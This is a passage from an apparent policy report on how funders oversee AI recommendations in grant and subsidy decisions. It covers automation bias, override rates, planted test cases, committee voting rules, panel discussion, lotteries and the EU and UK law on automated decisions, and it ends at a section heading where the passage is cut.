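Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that this pressure exists and suggest that it may explain why two reviewers confirmed the removal of a winning project. But they argue that reviewers should restore a proposal whenever in doubt, because wrongly restoring one wastes a few hours of peer review, while wrongly discarding one can lose a valuable project. They also argue that hiding the flag would defeat the purpose of a check based only on reasonable doubt and would require as much work as a full review.

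The argument about costs is right. If peer review of a restored proposal costs €2,000 and losing a winner costs €100,000, restoring a proposal is worthwhile when it has more than a 2% chance of winning. The average proposal has about a 4% chance, so reviewers should confirm a removal only when they think the proposal's chance is less than half the average.

But this doesn't answer the reviewers' objection, because the foundation's instruction applies only once they have a doubt, and they worry that the flag will stop them from having one. If a reviewer reads an unusual method as a sign of weakness because three models have already rated the proposal weak, a low threshold for doubt won't help.

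The trial can't show how much the flag mattered. Both reviewers also discarded an unflagged winner, which suggests that a quick reading may be unfair to unusual proposals even without a flag. However, at least one model had flagged 216 of the 229 proposals in the batch, so reviewers had good reason to expect weak proposals throughout.

### Automation bias and unwarranted override

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent scrutiny. It lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch. It can also make people overlook problems that the machine failed to flag, as when a reviewer doesn't read a budget closely because there was no warning about it.

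Unwarranted override is the opposite mistake, in which a reviewer overturns a correct recommendation. Researchers often call the underlying tendency algorithm aversion. Warning staff about automation bias may simply lead to more unwarranted overrides, so a funder needs to measure both mistakes.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested how 1,592 members of the American public and a group of cadets from the US Military Academy responded to correct and incorrect advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' training or experience seems to have made them less likely to follow bad advice without making them more willing to accept good advice.

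An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is closer to funding decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

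The figure may show almost the opposite of automation bias. If each decision was a choice between two candidates, someone who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time. The EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that participants in the experiment largely ignored the advice. They were no more likely to reject biased recommendations than fair ones, so they still failed to correct for discrimination. In a later summary, the EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. This suggests that a funder does more good by fixing a biased model than by asking staff to compensate for it.

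Effort also affects whether people correct an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Many grant systems also make it more work to override a recommendation than to accept it. If a programme officer can accept with one click but has to fill in a form to override, some errors will go uncorrected because the officer is busy.

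However, experiments may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Several of the nine recruited people through an online marketplace that pays by the task, which rewards speed, and asked them to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts doing work similar to their own, and the studies that did find it in such experts had much weaker evidence. A scientist who reviews proposals in their own field should therefore be less prone to automation bias than these experiments suggest, unless the funder gives them too little time to use their knowledge.

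Staff who apply legal rules may be more likely to trust AI recommendations too much. *Co-constructing Sociotechnical AI Governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on eligibility for benefits, and suggests that caseworkers may trust it too much because they think it simply applies the law. This suggestion comes from an exercise in mapping what could go wrong rather than from measuring how caseworkers behave. The concern is plausible for subsidies, where a rule can be clear but the software can misread the claimant's documents.

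### Can people and AI do better together?

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which an algorithm helped workers decide which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, but they didn't follow the algorithm mechanically. Grimon and Mills calculate that people and the algorithm together would be more efficient and fairer than the algorithm alone.

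The trial is valuable because it measured harm to children as well as agreement with the algorithm. Few funders could copy it exactly, because injuries appear in hospital records within months, while a research grant may take a decade to produce results. The trial does show that a person can add something to a prediction. A caseworker may know from a phone call that a family's situation has changed, and a programme officer may know that a charity has just lost its director.

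Older research did not find such gains consistently. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the better judge, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The models in those experiments are now old, but the pattern matches the earlier calculation, in which reviewers did more harm than good once a model was accurate enough.

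In lending, people have improved on a model's recommendations. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment in which some lenders could use a slider to adjust a machine's credit recommendations, and this discretion led to better lending decisions. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, also argues in a case study that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. Lenders often have information about a borrower that a model lacks, whereas a grant reviewer who reads only the text given to the model has less to add.

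### Why an override rate isn't enough

Many funders would find it easiest to monitor reviewers by counting overrides, but the override rate alone can't distinguish good reviewing from bad. A very low rate doesn't prove that nobody is checking, nor does a high one prove that staff are thinking for themselves.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and two teams of reviewers each check all of them.

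| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overturned, out of 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Correct recommendations overturned, out of 900 | 20 | 72 |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong decisions after the check | 60 | 164 |

Team A and Team B have the same override rate. Team A reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 60. Team B overturns recommendations at random and increases the number to 164, so the funder would do better without Team B.

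A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. If a better model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations and Team A works as well as before, the team's override rate drops from 8% to about 3.4%, which a manager might mistake for complacency.

The "la Caixa" Foundation's figures raise the same problem. Reviewers restored 26% of flagged proposals in 2022 and 38% in 2025. They may have become more independent after discussing the trial, the models may have got worse, or applicants may have got better at writing proposals that seem to deserve a reading. Because either reviewer can restore a proposal, it is also hard to infer each reviewer's judgments from the rate. The 36% restored in 2023 would result if each reviewer independently chose a fifth of the flagged proposals, or if both chose the same 36%. The foundation could distinguish these two cases by publishing how often both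 reviewers wanted to restore the same proposal.

Agreement rates are a weak measure of automation bias because they count people who agree after checking the evidence the same as people who agree without looking. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), for example, measures automation bias in parole decisions by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. To tell the two groups apart, a funder needs some cases where it knows the recommendation is wrong.

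### Planted test cases

A funder can create such cases by planting errors. In a subsidy scheme, staff could take 50 past claims, change an invoice total or a date in each so that the model's recommendation to pay is wrong, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. If reviewers catch 30 of the 50, their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a plausible range of 45% to 74%. At £100 per check, using that range in the cut-off calculation gives a lower cut-off between about £135 and £220.

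The test also needs cases where the recommendation is right, since a reviewer who overrides everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The software must stop any test claim before payment. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. The funder should judge the team rather than individuals, because a person who catches six out of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%.

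Planted cases are also useful in training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing overseers cases known to be wrong and making clear that they are allowed to override. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues more broadly that human oversight should be tested, not just assumed to work. It cites a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after less than 20 minutes in autonomous mode, by which time its operator had stopped paying attention.

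Planting errors in research proposals is harder, because nobody can be certain which ones deserve funding. The 13 proposals without a flag in the "la Caixa" trial were a small test of this kind, and the reviewers wrongly discarded the one known winner among them. The foundation could repeat the test every year with proposals that will go to peer review whatever the two reviewers decide, so no applicant would lose out. But only about one in seven reviewed proposals reached the interviews in 2025. Fifty proposals planted at random would include about seven finalists, so a useful estimate would take several rounds.

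### Judging before seeing the recommendation

In one approach, a reviewer records a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, then decides whether to change it. The recommendation can't affect the provisional decision, so comparing it with the final one shows the AI's influence directly. If a reviewer changes a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the recommendation, this is evidence of automation bias. Keeping a wrong decision when the AI recommended the right one suggests aversion to the AI's advice.

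Stanford Impact Labs ran its usual process before showing decision-makers the AI reports, which made it possible to tell what the reports added. The disadvantage of this order is that people have to assess every case without help first, so the AI can improve decisions but saves little work. Reviewers may also become attached to their first answer and accept only advice that supports it.

A funder that uses AI to select cases for checking can keep most of the time saved even if it hides the flags by mixing flagged and unflagged proposals. The "la Caixa" reviewers could receive the 122 flagged proposals from 2025 mixed with 122 others, and say for each whether they would have a reasonable doubt about removing it. At half an hour per check, this would take another 122 hours and reduce the net saving from about 1,020 hours to 900. The foundation's argument that hiding the flag requires a full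 review seems too pessimistic, because reviewers can answer the same quick question about every proposal. Mixing the proposals also means that reviewers can no longer assume nearly all of them are weak.

This method addresses the bias a flag causes, but not the bias reviewers already have. A mixed batch wouldn't have saved an unusual proposal that both reviewers thought unlikely to succeed. The method also can't be used when reviewers are checking the AI's own output, such as a draft assessment. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which presents two studies of people checking an AI that is usually but not always right, stresses how hard it is to help people who can already see the AI's answer.

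### Written reasons for agreeing

If reviewers have to write reasons only when they override a recommendation, overriding takes more work than agreeing. Asking for a reason either way removes this incentive to agree. In the data-labelling experiment, people corrected fewer errors when corrections took more effort, so equalising the effort should help, although the experiment didn't test written reasons.

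The reason has to refer to evidence, or reviewers will paste in the same sentence each time, such as "I agree with the AI assessment", which doesn't show that they checked anything. Staff reviewing the pandemic loans, for example, cleared many flagged borrowers with memos that never mentioned the reason for the flag. A reason like "The accounts on page 12 cover 2023, but the call requires 2024" shows that the reviewer looked, and a colleague can confirm it in a minute. An AI system also shouldn't draft the reason, since the Portuguese reviewers who received AI summaries kept them almost unchanged.

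If a written reason takes two minutes, giving one for each of 1,000 agreements with the AI takes about 33 hours. A funder with many small claims could ask for reasons on only a random tenth of agreements, chosen after the reviewer has decided. That would take just over three hours, and reviewers would still need to be ready to explain any decision.

### Limits on cases per hour

None of these remedies works if reviewers have no time to read. Suppose a careful check takes ten minutes and catches 60% of errors, while a five-minute check catches only 15% because most of that time goes on opening the file and finding the right document. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, a careful reviewer checks six cases an hour and catches 0.36 errors on average, while a rushed reviewer checks twelve and catches 0.18, half as many.

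The right limit on cases per hour depends on the scheme, and a funder can find it by planting errors in some cases. It could randomly assign reviewers to check either six or twelve cases an hour and compare what share of the planted errors each group catches. The faster pace is fine if detection barely changes, but if it drops sharply, the funder should raise its cut-off for review, as it would in any other shortage of reviewers, so that they have fewer cases and can check each one properly.

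Targets can undermine a limit if managers judge staff by the number of cases they close, because an override that takes 20 minutes makes a conscientious officer look slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that overriding should not harm an officer's career under such targets. One simple way to do this is to leave time spent on overrides out of productivity figures. A funder can also watch for decisions made too quickly to be real checks. If an officer approves a 50-page application 40 seconds after opening it, the decision was in practice automatic, and the funder should include it when calculating the error rate for automatic decisions.

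## Committee sign-off

The earlier cost calculation used invented detection rates. Under those rates, a committee was worth its cost only when the expected loss was high, because it caught few errors that a cheaper reviewer would miss. How much a real committee adds depends on whether its members judge independently.

A committee can also compare applications with one another. Reviewers who each read two proposals can't tell whether four of the ten highest-rated ones study the same disease with the same method. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panels may discard biased or ill-informed reviews, balance kinds of research such as qualitative and quantitative work, and settle near-ties at the funding line.

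Committee members share responsibility for the decisions they sign off. This can protect a member who backs a risky project, but it can also leave nobody answerable for a bad award. A funder can reduce that danger by recording how each member voted and why.

### Approval by all or approval by any

The standard model of how groups combine fallible judgements comes from the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. Their discussion paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), published in final form in the *American Economic Review* in 1986, compares a "hierarchy", in which a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it, with a "polyarchy", in which one approval is enough.

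If two evaluators independently approve a project with probability *p* each, both approve with probability *p*², and at least one approves with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². Requiring only one approval therefore lets through more good projects and more bad ones than requiring both.

Suppose each reviewer approves a good application with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and that 20 of 100 applications are good. The table gives the results for two decisions. For a final award, funding a good application gains £50,000 and funding a weak one loses £50,000. For an early screen, keeping a good application is worth £50,000, while keeping a weak one wastes £2,000 of review time. The net gains exclude the cost of these reviewers.

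| Rule | Good project approved | Weak project approved | Net gain, final award | Net gain, early screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.80 | 0.30 | −£400,000 | £752,000 |
| Both of two | 0.64 | 0.09 | £280,000 | £626,000 |
| Either of two | 0.96 | 0.51 | −£1,080,000 | £878,000 |
| Majority of three | 0.90 | 0.22 | £32,000 | £861,000 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.03 | £404,000 | £508,000 |

Requiring every reviewer's approval works best at the award stage, because weak applications outnumber good ones and each mistake is expensive. At the screening stage, it is better to let either of two reviewers approve an application, since giving a good one a second chance has little downside. The "la Caixa" Foundation uses this rule, letting either reviewer restore a proposal its models have flagged.

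Sah and Stiglitz point out that the choice between the two arrangements depends on split votes. With two reviewers, a good project gets a split vote 32% of the time and a weak one 42%. A funder should approve split cases only if the expected gain from the good ones exceeds the expected loss from the weak ones.

A committee can also choose a rule between these extremes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that a majority vote is best when reviewers make both kinds of error equally often and a project funded at random would break even on average. When the pool of applications is weaker, the best rule requires more approvals. For the awards in the table, a committee of five does best by requiring four approvals. This rule funds 74% of good projects and 3% of weak ones, for a net gain of £614,000. That is £210,000 more than requiring unanimity from a committee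 of three, so the two extra readings per application are worthwhile if each reading costs less than about £1,050.

Reviewers can also work one after another to save reviewing time. If three reviewers must all approve an application, the second reads only what the first approved, and the third only what both approved. The 100 applications then take about 160 readings instead of 300, with the same decisions. Sah and Stiglitz note that such a sequence can take longer than a simultaneous review, which may matter more to applicants than the saving in reviewers' time.

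The model makes the strong assumption that each reviewer reports only a yes or a no, whereas real members can explain a fatal flaw that the others missed. The basic version also has no fixed budget. In the example, a majority of three approves about 35 applications, so a funder with ten grants would still have to rank them.

Reviewers may also change their standards when they know who else is checking. In the 1985 paper, evaluators who act alone become stricter, because nobody will recheck their approvals and some of the projects they see have already failed elsewhere. Once evaluators adjust, letting any one of them approve a project can do better even when most projects are bad, which reverses the result in the table. A funder can't count on staff to adjust ideally, because a reviewer who knows that a committee will look at a case later may read it less carefully.

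### When every member has read the same AI summary

Extra committee members improve decisions only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three members judge independently in half of all cases, and in the other half adopt the verdict of a shared AI summary that is as accurate as one reviewer. A majority vote then approves 85% of good projects and 26% of weak ones. Both rates are halfway between those of an independent committee and those of a single reviewer. If the members always follow the summary, the committee is no more accurate than one reviewer, though the funder still pays three.

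Correlation has a similar effect when members give scores. If the errors of *n* equally accurate members have a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, their average score is only as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent members.

| Correlation between members' errors | Three members are worth | Ten members are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
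| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

At a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 3.3 independent ones. The funder would therefore gain more by making members' judgements less alike than by adding people.

A committee can magnify a shared mistake. Suppose an AI summary leaves out the fact that a proposed trial has too few patients to detect any effect, and this raises each member's chance of approving the weak proposal from 30% to 70%. A majority of a three-member committee would then approve it 78% of the time, compared with 70% for one member who read the same summary.

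Shared information can cause this problem without AI too, as it may have done among the British panel members who saw the reviewers' scores first. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that these members may also have agreed closely because regular panellists use the scoring scale more consistently. Either way, the agreement doesn't show that their judgements were more accurate.

Committee members should record a score before they see the model's score or summary. If reading every proposal in full takes too long, the committee can divide the work. Suppose a committee of five has 50 proposals, and each takes an hour to read in full or ten minutes in summary. If everyone reads every proposal in full, the total is 250 hours. If everyone reads only the summaries, it is about 42. If two members read each proposal in full without the summary and the other three read only the summary, the total is 125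 hours, and each proposal has two readers who can notice what the summary left out.

### What discussion changes

Discussion could correct mistakes that voting can't, since a statistician can tell the other members that patients are missing from the data. But the evidence that discussion makes scores more reliable is weak. *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals* (Fogelholm et al., 2012) compared two panels' assessments of the same 65 proposals. The weighted kappa between the panels' final scores was 0.23, the same as when the researchers averaged the scores that reviewers had given before the discussion.

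Discussion may produce agreement within a panel without making its result easier for another panel to reproduce. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier and colleagues (2017) convened four mock NIH panels to assess the same applications. After discussion, agreement rose within each panel but fell between panels. One panel may treat a missing control group as a fatal flaw while another treats it as a minor one. A funder that observes only one panel might mistake its growing consensus for accuracy.

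The Swiss National Science Foundation tested whether it needed to hold panel meetings. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri et al., 2021) compares the foundation's normal procedure with a simplified one for 134 postdoctoral fellowship applications. Normally, two panel members scored each application, the clearest cases were funded or rejected without discussion, and the panel debated the rest. The simplified procedure used only the same two members' written scores. It reached the same decision for 87% of applications and would have halved the cost of evaluation.

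The two procedures agreed almost completely on the clear cases, which the panel hadn't discussed. They agreed on only 73% of the cases it did discuss. If about half of those won funding, a coin toss would have matched the panel about 50% of the time. The meeting therefore changed roughly a quarter of the decisions it considered, but the study can't show whether it improved them. Overall agreement fell to 81% when a third expert's score was added, which may mean only that another opinion changes close decisions.

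These studies mostly measure agreement, which leaves out some of the reasons panels meet. A panel that turns down a good proposal because it has already chosen three similar ones will disagree with the individual scores, and it may be right. The same is true when it discards a review by someone who misunderstood the method. A funder could find out how often this happens by asking the chair to record the reason for each change of rank. If most of the reasons concern overlap between projects, a short meeting about the shortlist would be enough, and individuals could do the scoring.

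### How NIH rations panel time

NIH first cut the share of applications that most panels discuss, from about half to 30–35%, as an emergency measure. Reed (2025), in *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*, explains that a lapse in federal funding led NIH to cancel more than 370 meetings in October and November 2025, which were to review more than 24,000 applications. Discussing fewer applications allowed nearly all the rescheduled meetings to finish in a day. NIH has kept the limit because of the number of applications, which reached a record 33,640 for the May 2026 round.

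The rule saves panel time on applications with little chance, but triage based on average scores can leave out the cases where discussion would help most. On NIH's scale, where 1 is the best score, an application with scores of 1, 2 and 8 averages 3.7 and ranks below one with three scores of 3. Yet the first has two strong supporters and one severe critic, and a ten-minute discussion might reveal which of them is mistaken. A funder could reserve a few places on the agenda for applications with a wide spread of scores.

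Discussion also involves fewer independent readings than the number of votes suggests. If 17 of a panel's 20 voting members know the proposal mainly from the three assigned reviewers' critiques and the conversation, the panel's 20 scores contain much less information than 20 separate readings would.

In August 2026 NIH proposed to stop reporting the panel's overall score. Under the proposal, NIH would put each application in one of three categories:

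- **Most competitive:** the top 25% of overall scores.
- **Competitive:** the next 25%.
- **Not discussed:** the rest.

Panels would still vote and NIH would still calculate overall scores, but it would withhold those scores from applicants, programme staff, institute leaders and advisory councils. These groups would still see the written critiques and the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria. NIH argues that overall scores are imperfect estimates and that staff give them too much weight compared with the critiques, scientific opportunities and the agency's priorities.

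The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objects that scores can still separate an application near the top of the group from one near the bottom, even if they may not separate two close ones. It expects peer review to work more like an eligibility screen, with administrators choosing among the applications that pass. Without scores, it would also be harder for advisory councils, Congress and the public to tell when a funding decision departs from the reviewers' judgement.

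Both sides have a point. The NIH analysis described earlier found scores informative only for the top 2% of grants, so most of the distinctions that NIH wants to hide may carry little information about a project's success. But the proposal would also merge the very top with the rest of the best quarter. A separate category for the top few per cent would keep the most useful part of the score. NIH could also publish the scores after making the awards, so that outsiders could see where staff had departed from them.

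The size of the top category leaves staff a lot of discretion. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous NIH reviewer, puts the overall success rate at about 13% in fiscal year 2025, down from about 20%. At that rate, nearly half of the "most competitive" applications would go unfunded even if every award went to one of them. DrugMonkey suspects that staff already rely less on scores, and wonders whether reviewers will start writing critiques to please them. This is one reviewer's impression, partly from memory, but reviewers who can no longer use a score to argue for a project do have an incentive to exaggerate in the text.

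The proposal also assumes that panels discuss half of all applications, but under the current rule most discuss about a third. Applications between the top third and the top half get no final panel score, so NIH would have to restore the longer meetings or redefine the "competitive" category.

Comments closed on 13 October 2026. They will inform a final recommendation, according to NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026). NIH appears not to have announced a decision by early November. DrugMonkey still described the change as a proposal on 2 November, and Open Research Funders Group's *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) set out the group's concerns and alternatives on 3 November.

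### Which AI-screened cases deserve a committee

Committee sign-off is easiest to justify for large awards, because an error can cost as much as several readings or more. Large awards also take up more of the budget, so it matters more whether they duplicate other projects. A committee adds less when a large claim depends on a fact, such as whether a company owns the building it wants to insulate, because one person with access to the land register can settle that better than a group discussion can.

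Disagreement between the model and a reviewer is a useful trigger but easy to misread. Suppose again that 20 of 100 applications are good, and a reviewer approves 80% of good ones and 30% of weak ones. A less accurate model recommends 70% of good ones and 40% of weak ones, and its errors are independent of the reviewer's.

| Reviewer | Model | Applications | Good ones among them | Share that are good |
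|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 20.8 | 11.2 | 54% |
| Approve | Reject | 19.2 | 4.8 | 25% |
| Reject | Approve | 25.2 | 2.8 | 11% |
| Reject | Reject | 34.8 | 1.2 | 3% |

Applications that both the reviewer and the model approve are the most doubtful cases here, since almost half of them are weak. If the funder sent only disagreements to the committee and funded every application that both approved, it would fund nearly ten weak projects. The committee should see everything the reviewer approves, which is 40 applications containing 16 of the 20 good ones. It could then look at a few of the 25 that only the model approves, starting with those where a wrongful rejection would do the most harm.

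In an entitlement scheme where 95% of claims are valid, approval by both the AI and the reviewer would leave much less doubt, and disagreements between them would deserve more of the committee's time. The funder therefore needs to count how often each combination of AI and reviewer decisions turns out to be wrong in its own scheme. These counts are of little use if the reviewer sees the AI recommendation before deciding.

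Unusual proposals need human judgement because the model has little evidence about them, but a majority vote may reject good ones. Suppose each member has only a 40% chance of recognising a good project that uses unusual methods. A majority of three will approve it 35% of the time, and a majority of five only 32%. If one member's approval is enough, a committee of three will approve it 78% of the time.

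Letting any one member approve a proposal would also let in many weak projects. If each member has a 20% chance of approving a weak unusual proposal, at least one of three will do so 49% of the time. A funder can limit this risk by allowing each member to champion one proposal per round, making a small first payment, and reviewing the project before paying more. It should also choose at least one member from outside the field's usual circle. In the "la Caixa" trial, reviewers wrongly discarded two winning projects, both of which differed from the kind that normally succeed. All of those reviewers had served on past committees.

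### Drawing lots among near-equal proposals

Some funders have reviewers set a quality threshold and then draw lots among the proposals that pass. Thelwall and colleagues' reasons for this are that judgements are subjective, peer review takes a lot of time, and reviewers may favour friends or particular groups. A narrower version draws lots only among proposals that a panel can't separate. In the Swiss study, the normal procedure used a lottery for eight of the 134 applications.

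Whether a lottery is better than more discussion depends on how much the panel can still learn and how much the choice matters. Suppose 40 proposals near the funding line compete for 20 grants. On average, a lottery will fund ten of the better 20. If the panel's ranking has a correlation of 0.2 with the proposals' true value, and both follow a bell curve, the panel will fund about 11.3 of them, or 1.3 more than the lottery. In the British cost study, panel members' time cost £911 per application, so assessing all 40 would cost about £36,000. The panel would be worth that cost only if a better project was worth at least £28,000 more than a worse one.

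The average request in that study was £849,000, and £28,000 is about 3% of that. For grants of this size, a panel with even slight insight could be a better choice than a lottery. The case for a lottery is much stronger for grants of £10,000. Even if these took a tenth of the panel's time, a better project would have to be worth £2,800 more than a worse one to justify using the panel, and proposals that reviewers consider nearly equal may not differ that much.

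A lottery also treats everyone in the pool alike, including applicants whose names or institutions might sway a panel. But it can't remove bias from the decision about who enters the pool. It also can't ensure a balanced portfolio, so a funder that wants at least two projects from each region has to run separate draws or set a quota. Some applicants will find it hard to accept that the outcome of months of work depended on chance, although a close panel decision may be nearly as arbitrary, but less openly so.

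AI makes the design of a lottery's pool more important. If a funder uses a model to reject 60% of applications and draws lots among the rest, the model's output is the only assessment of merit. People should therefore decide who enters the draw, or at least confirm the rejections. AI also makes proposals easier to write, which encourages applicants to flood a lottery, since each plausible entry has the same chance as a careful one. Limiting each applicant to one entry reduces this, provided the funder can confirm identities.

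Drawing lots also helps a funder test a model. Because neither the reviewers nor the model chose the winners from the pool, the funder can compare the results of projects that the model scored highly with those it scored poorly. If the high scorers do no better over several rounds, the funder has evidence that the model can't separate proposals near the funding line, and should stop using it to break ties.

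## What the law requires of the human decision

Most laws on automated decisions let a funder use AI recommendations. They restrict decisions about individuals in which no person is really involved, and they give the individual ways to challenge the result. They offer much less protection to universities, charities and companies. When an organisation applies for a grant, limits on the funder's use of AI are more likely to come from its founding statute or from general rules on how public bodies make decisions.

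### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online loan application as an example.

A funder may let software decide only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the funder relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

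EU data protection authorities finalised guidelines on these rules in 2018. One of their examples is an employer with tens of thousands of job applications, who may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A funder short of reviewers could make the same argument, but it would have to show that less intrusive methods, such as having staff read a one-page outline, would not work.

Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. If an official routinely applies the system's output, the decision is still solely automated. The "la Caixa" Foundation's check would probably pass this test, since its reviewers can restore flagged proposals and often do.

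In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a company that only supplied a score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, it gave her her score and a general explanation but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

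The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The same reasoning could apply to a funder that buys fraud or eligibility scores. If the funder's staff almost always follow those scores, both the supplier and the funder may have duties to the applicant.

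The judgment doesn't specify how often staff must follow a score before they are drawing strongly on it. A high rate of agreement alone can't settle the question, so a funder is in a better position if its records show what evidence the reviewer examined.

### Which grants Article 22 covers

The GDPR protects living people, so whether Article 22 applies depends partly on who the decision is about. Being refused a fellowship can end a researcher's career, which is probably a significant enough effect. A grant to a university is harder to classify because the university is the formal applicant, but the model may be scoring the lead researcher's record, and she may lose her job if the application fails. A foundation's grant to a charity will usually fall outside Article 22, unless the decision is really about a named person. The Court of Justice appears not to have ruled on any of these situations.

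The EU's own funding bodies, including the agency that runs the European Research Council, follow a separate regulation with an almost identical rule.

Research funders often face stricter limits in laws other than data protection law. Under the rules of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, independent experts evaluate proposals, and US law requires scientific peer review of NIH research grants. Even if data protection law allowed a model to choose which proposals to fund, these funders would still need a change to their own rules.

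### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on uses it classifies as high-risk. One such use is helping a public authority decide whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, or whether to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim it. Another is assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

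Suppliers will have to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay alert to automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A funder that buys a well-designed tool therefore still has to give its staff enough time and power to disagree with the tool's recommendations.

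The EU AI Act doesn't require a person to decide each case. The oversight it requires could mean monitoring a system that decides alone, although Article 22 of the GDPR may still prohibit that for decisions about individuals. Canada's directive requires a person to make the decision at its two highest impact levels.

Software that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type, can be exempt from the high-risk category. The exemption doesn't cover software that profiles people, such as a tool that predicts which claimants are likely to cheat.

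Research grants aren't on the list of high-risk uses. The preamble's examples of essential assistance include healthcare, social security and housing support. But software that evaluates job candidates is also high-risk, and a fellowship that pays a salary may be covered because it closely resembles a job. Farm subsidies are uncertain too, because a payment that a poor farmer needs to live on resembles public assistance more than a payment for planting hedges does.

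The table shows how the two laws seem likely to apply, given their wording and the limited case law.

| Decision | Article 22 of the GDPR | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Personal loan | Yes | Yes |
| Housing benefit | Yes | Yes |
| Subsidy to an individual farmer | Probably | Unsettled |
| Fellowship for a named researcher | Probably | Unsettled |
| Research grant to a university | Unsettled | Probably not |
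| Foundation grant to a charity | Probably not | Probably not |

### The UK's new rules

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it in February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The new rules allow solely automated decisions in most cases, even those that significantly affect someone, provided the organisation has safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result.

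The rules are stricter when a decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For example, a hardship fund whose software reads applicants' medical letters can't let the software decide alone unless applicants explicitly consent, or unless a contract or law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22D lets ministers define meaningful involvement more precisely in regulations. Under the earlier law, the UK's data protection regulator set out a standard that is still sensible, advising that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider additional factors, and have the authority to go against it.

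A British funder can therefore use the automatic route for individual applicants more easily than an EU funder. But it must be able to provide a human review when an applicant asks for one, so it has to keep someone who is qualified to do it.

Organisations don't have these data protection rights, but they have some protection against public funders. In a case decided in 1970, the Board of Trade had refused to pay investment grants on any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the refusal but said that a public body with discretion must stay willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The same principle should apply to a cut-off in software, so a public funder with discretion can set one but needs a way for an unusual applicant to argue for an exception.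 Private foundations generally don't have this duty.

### US federal rules and the budget office's tool

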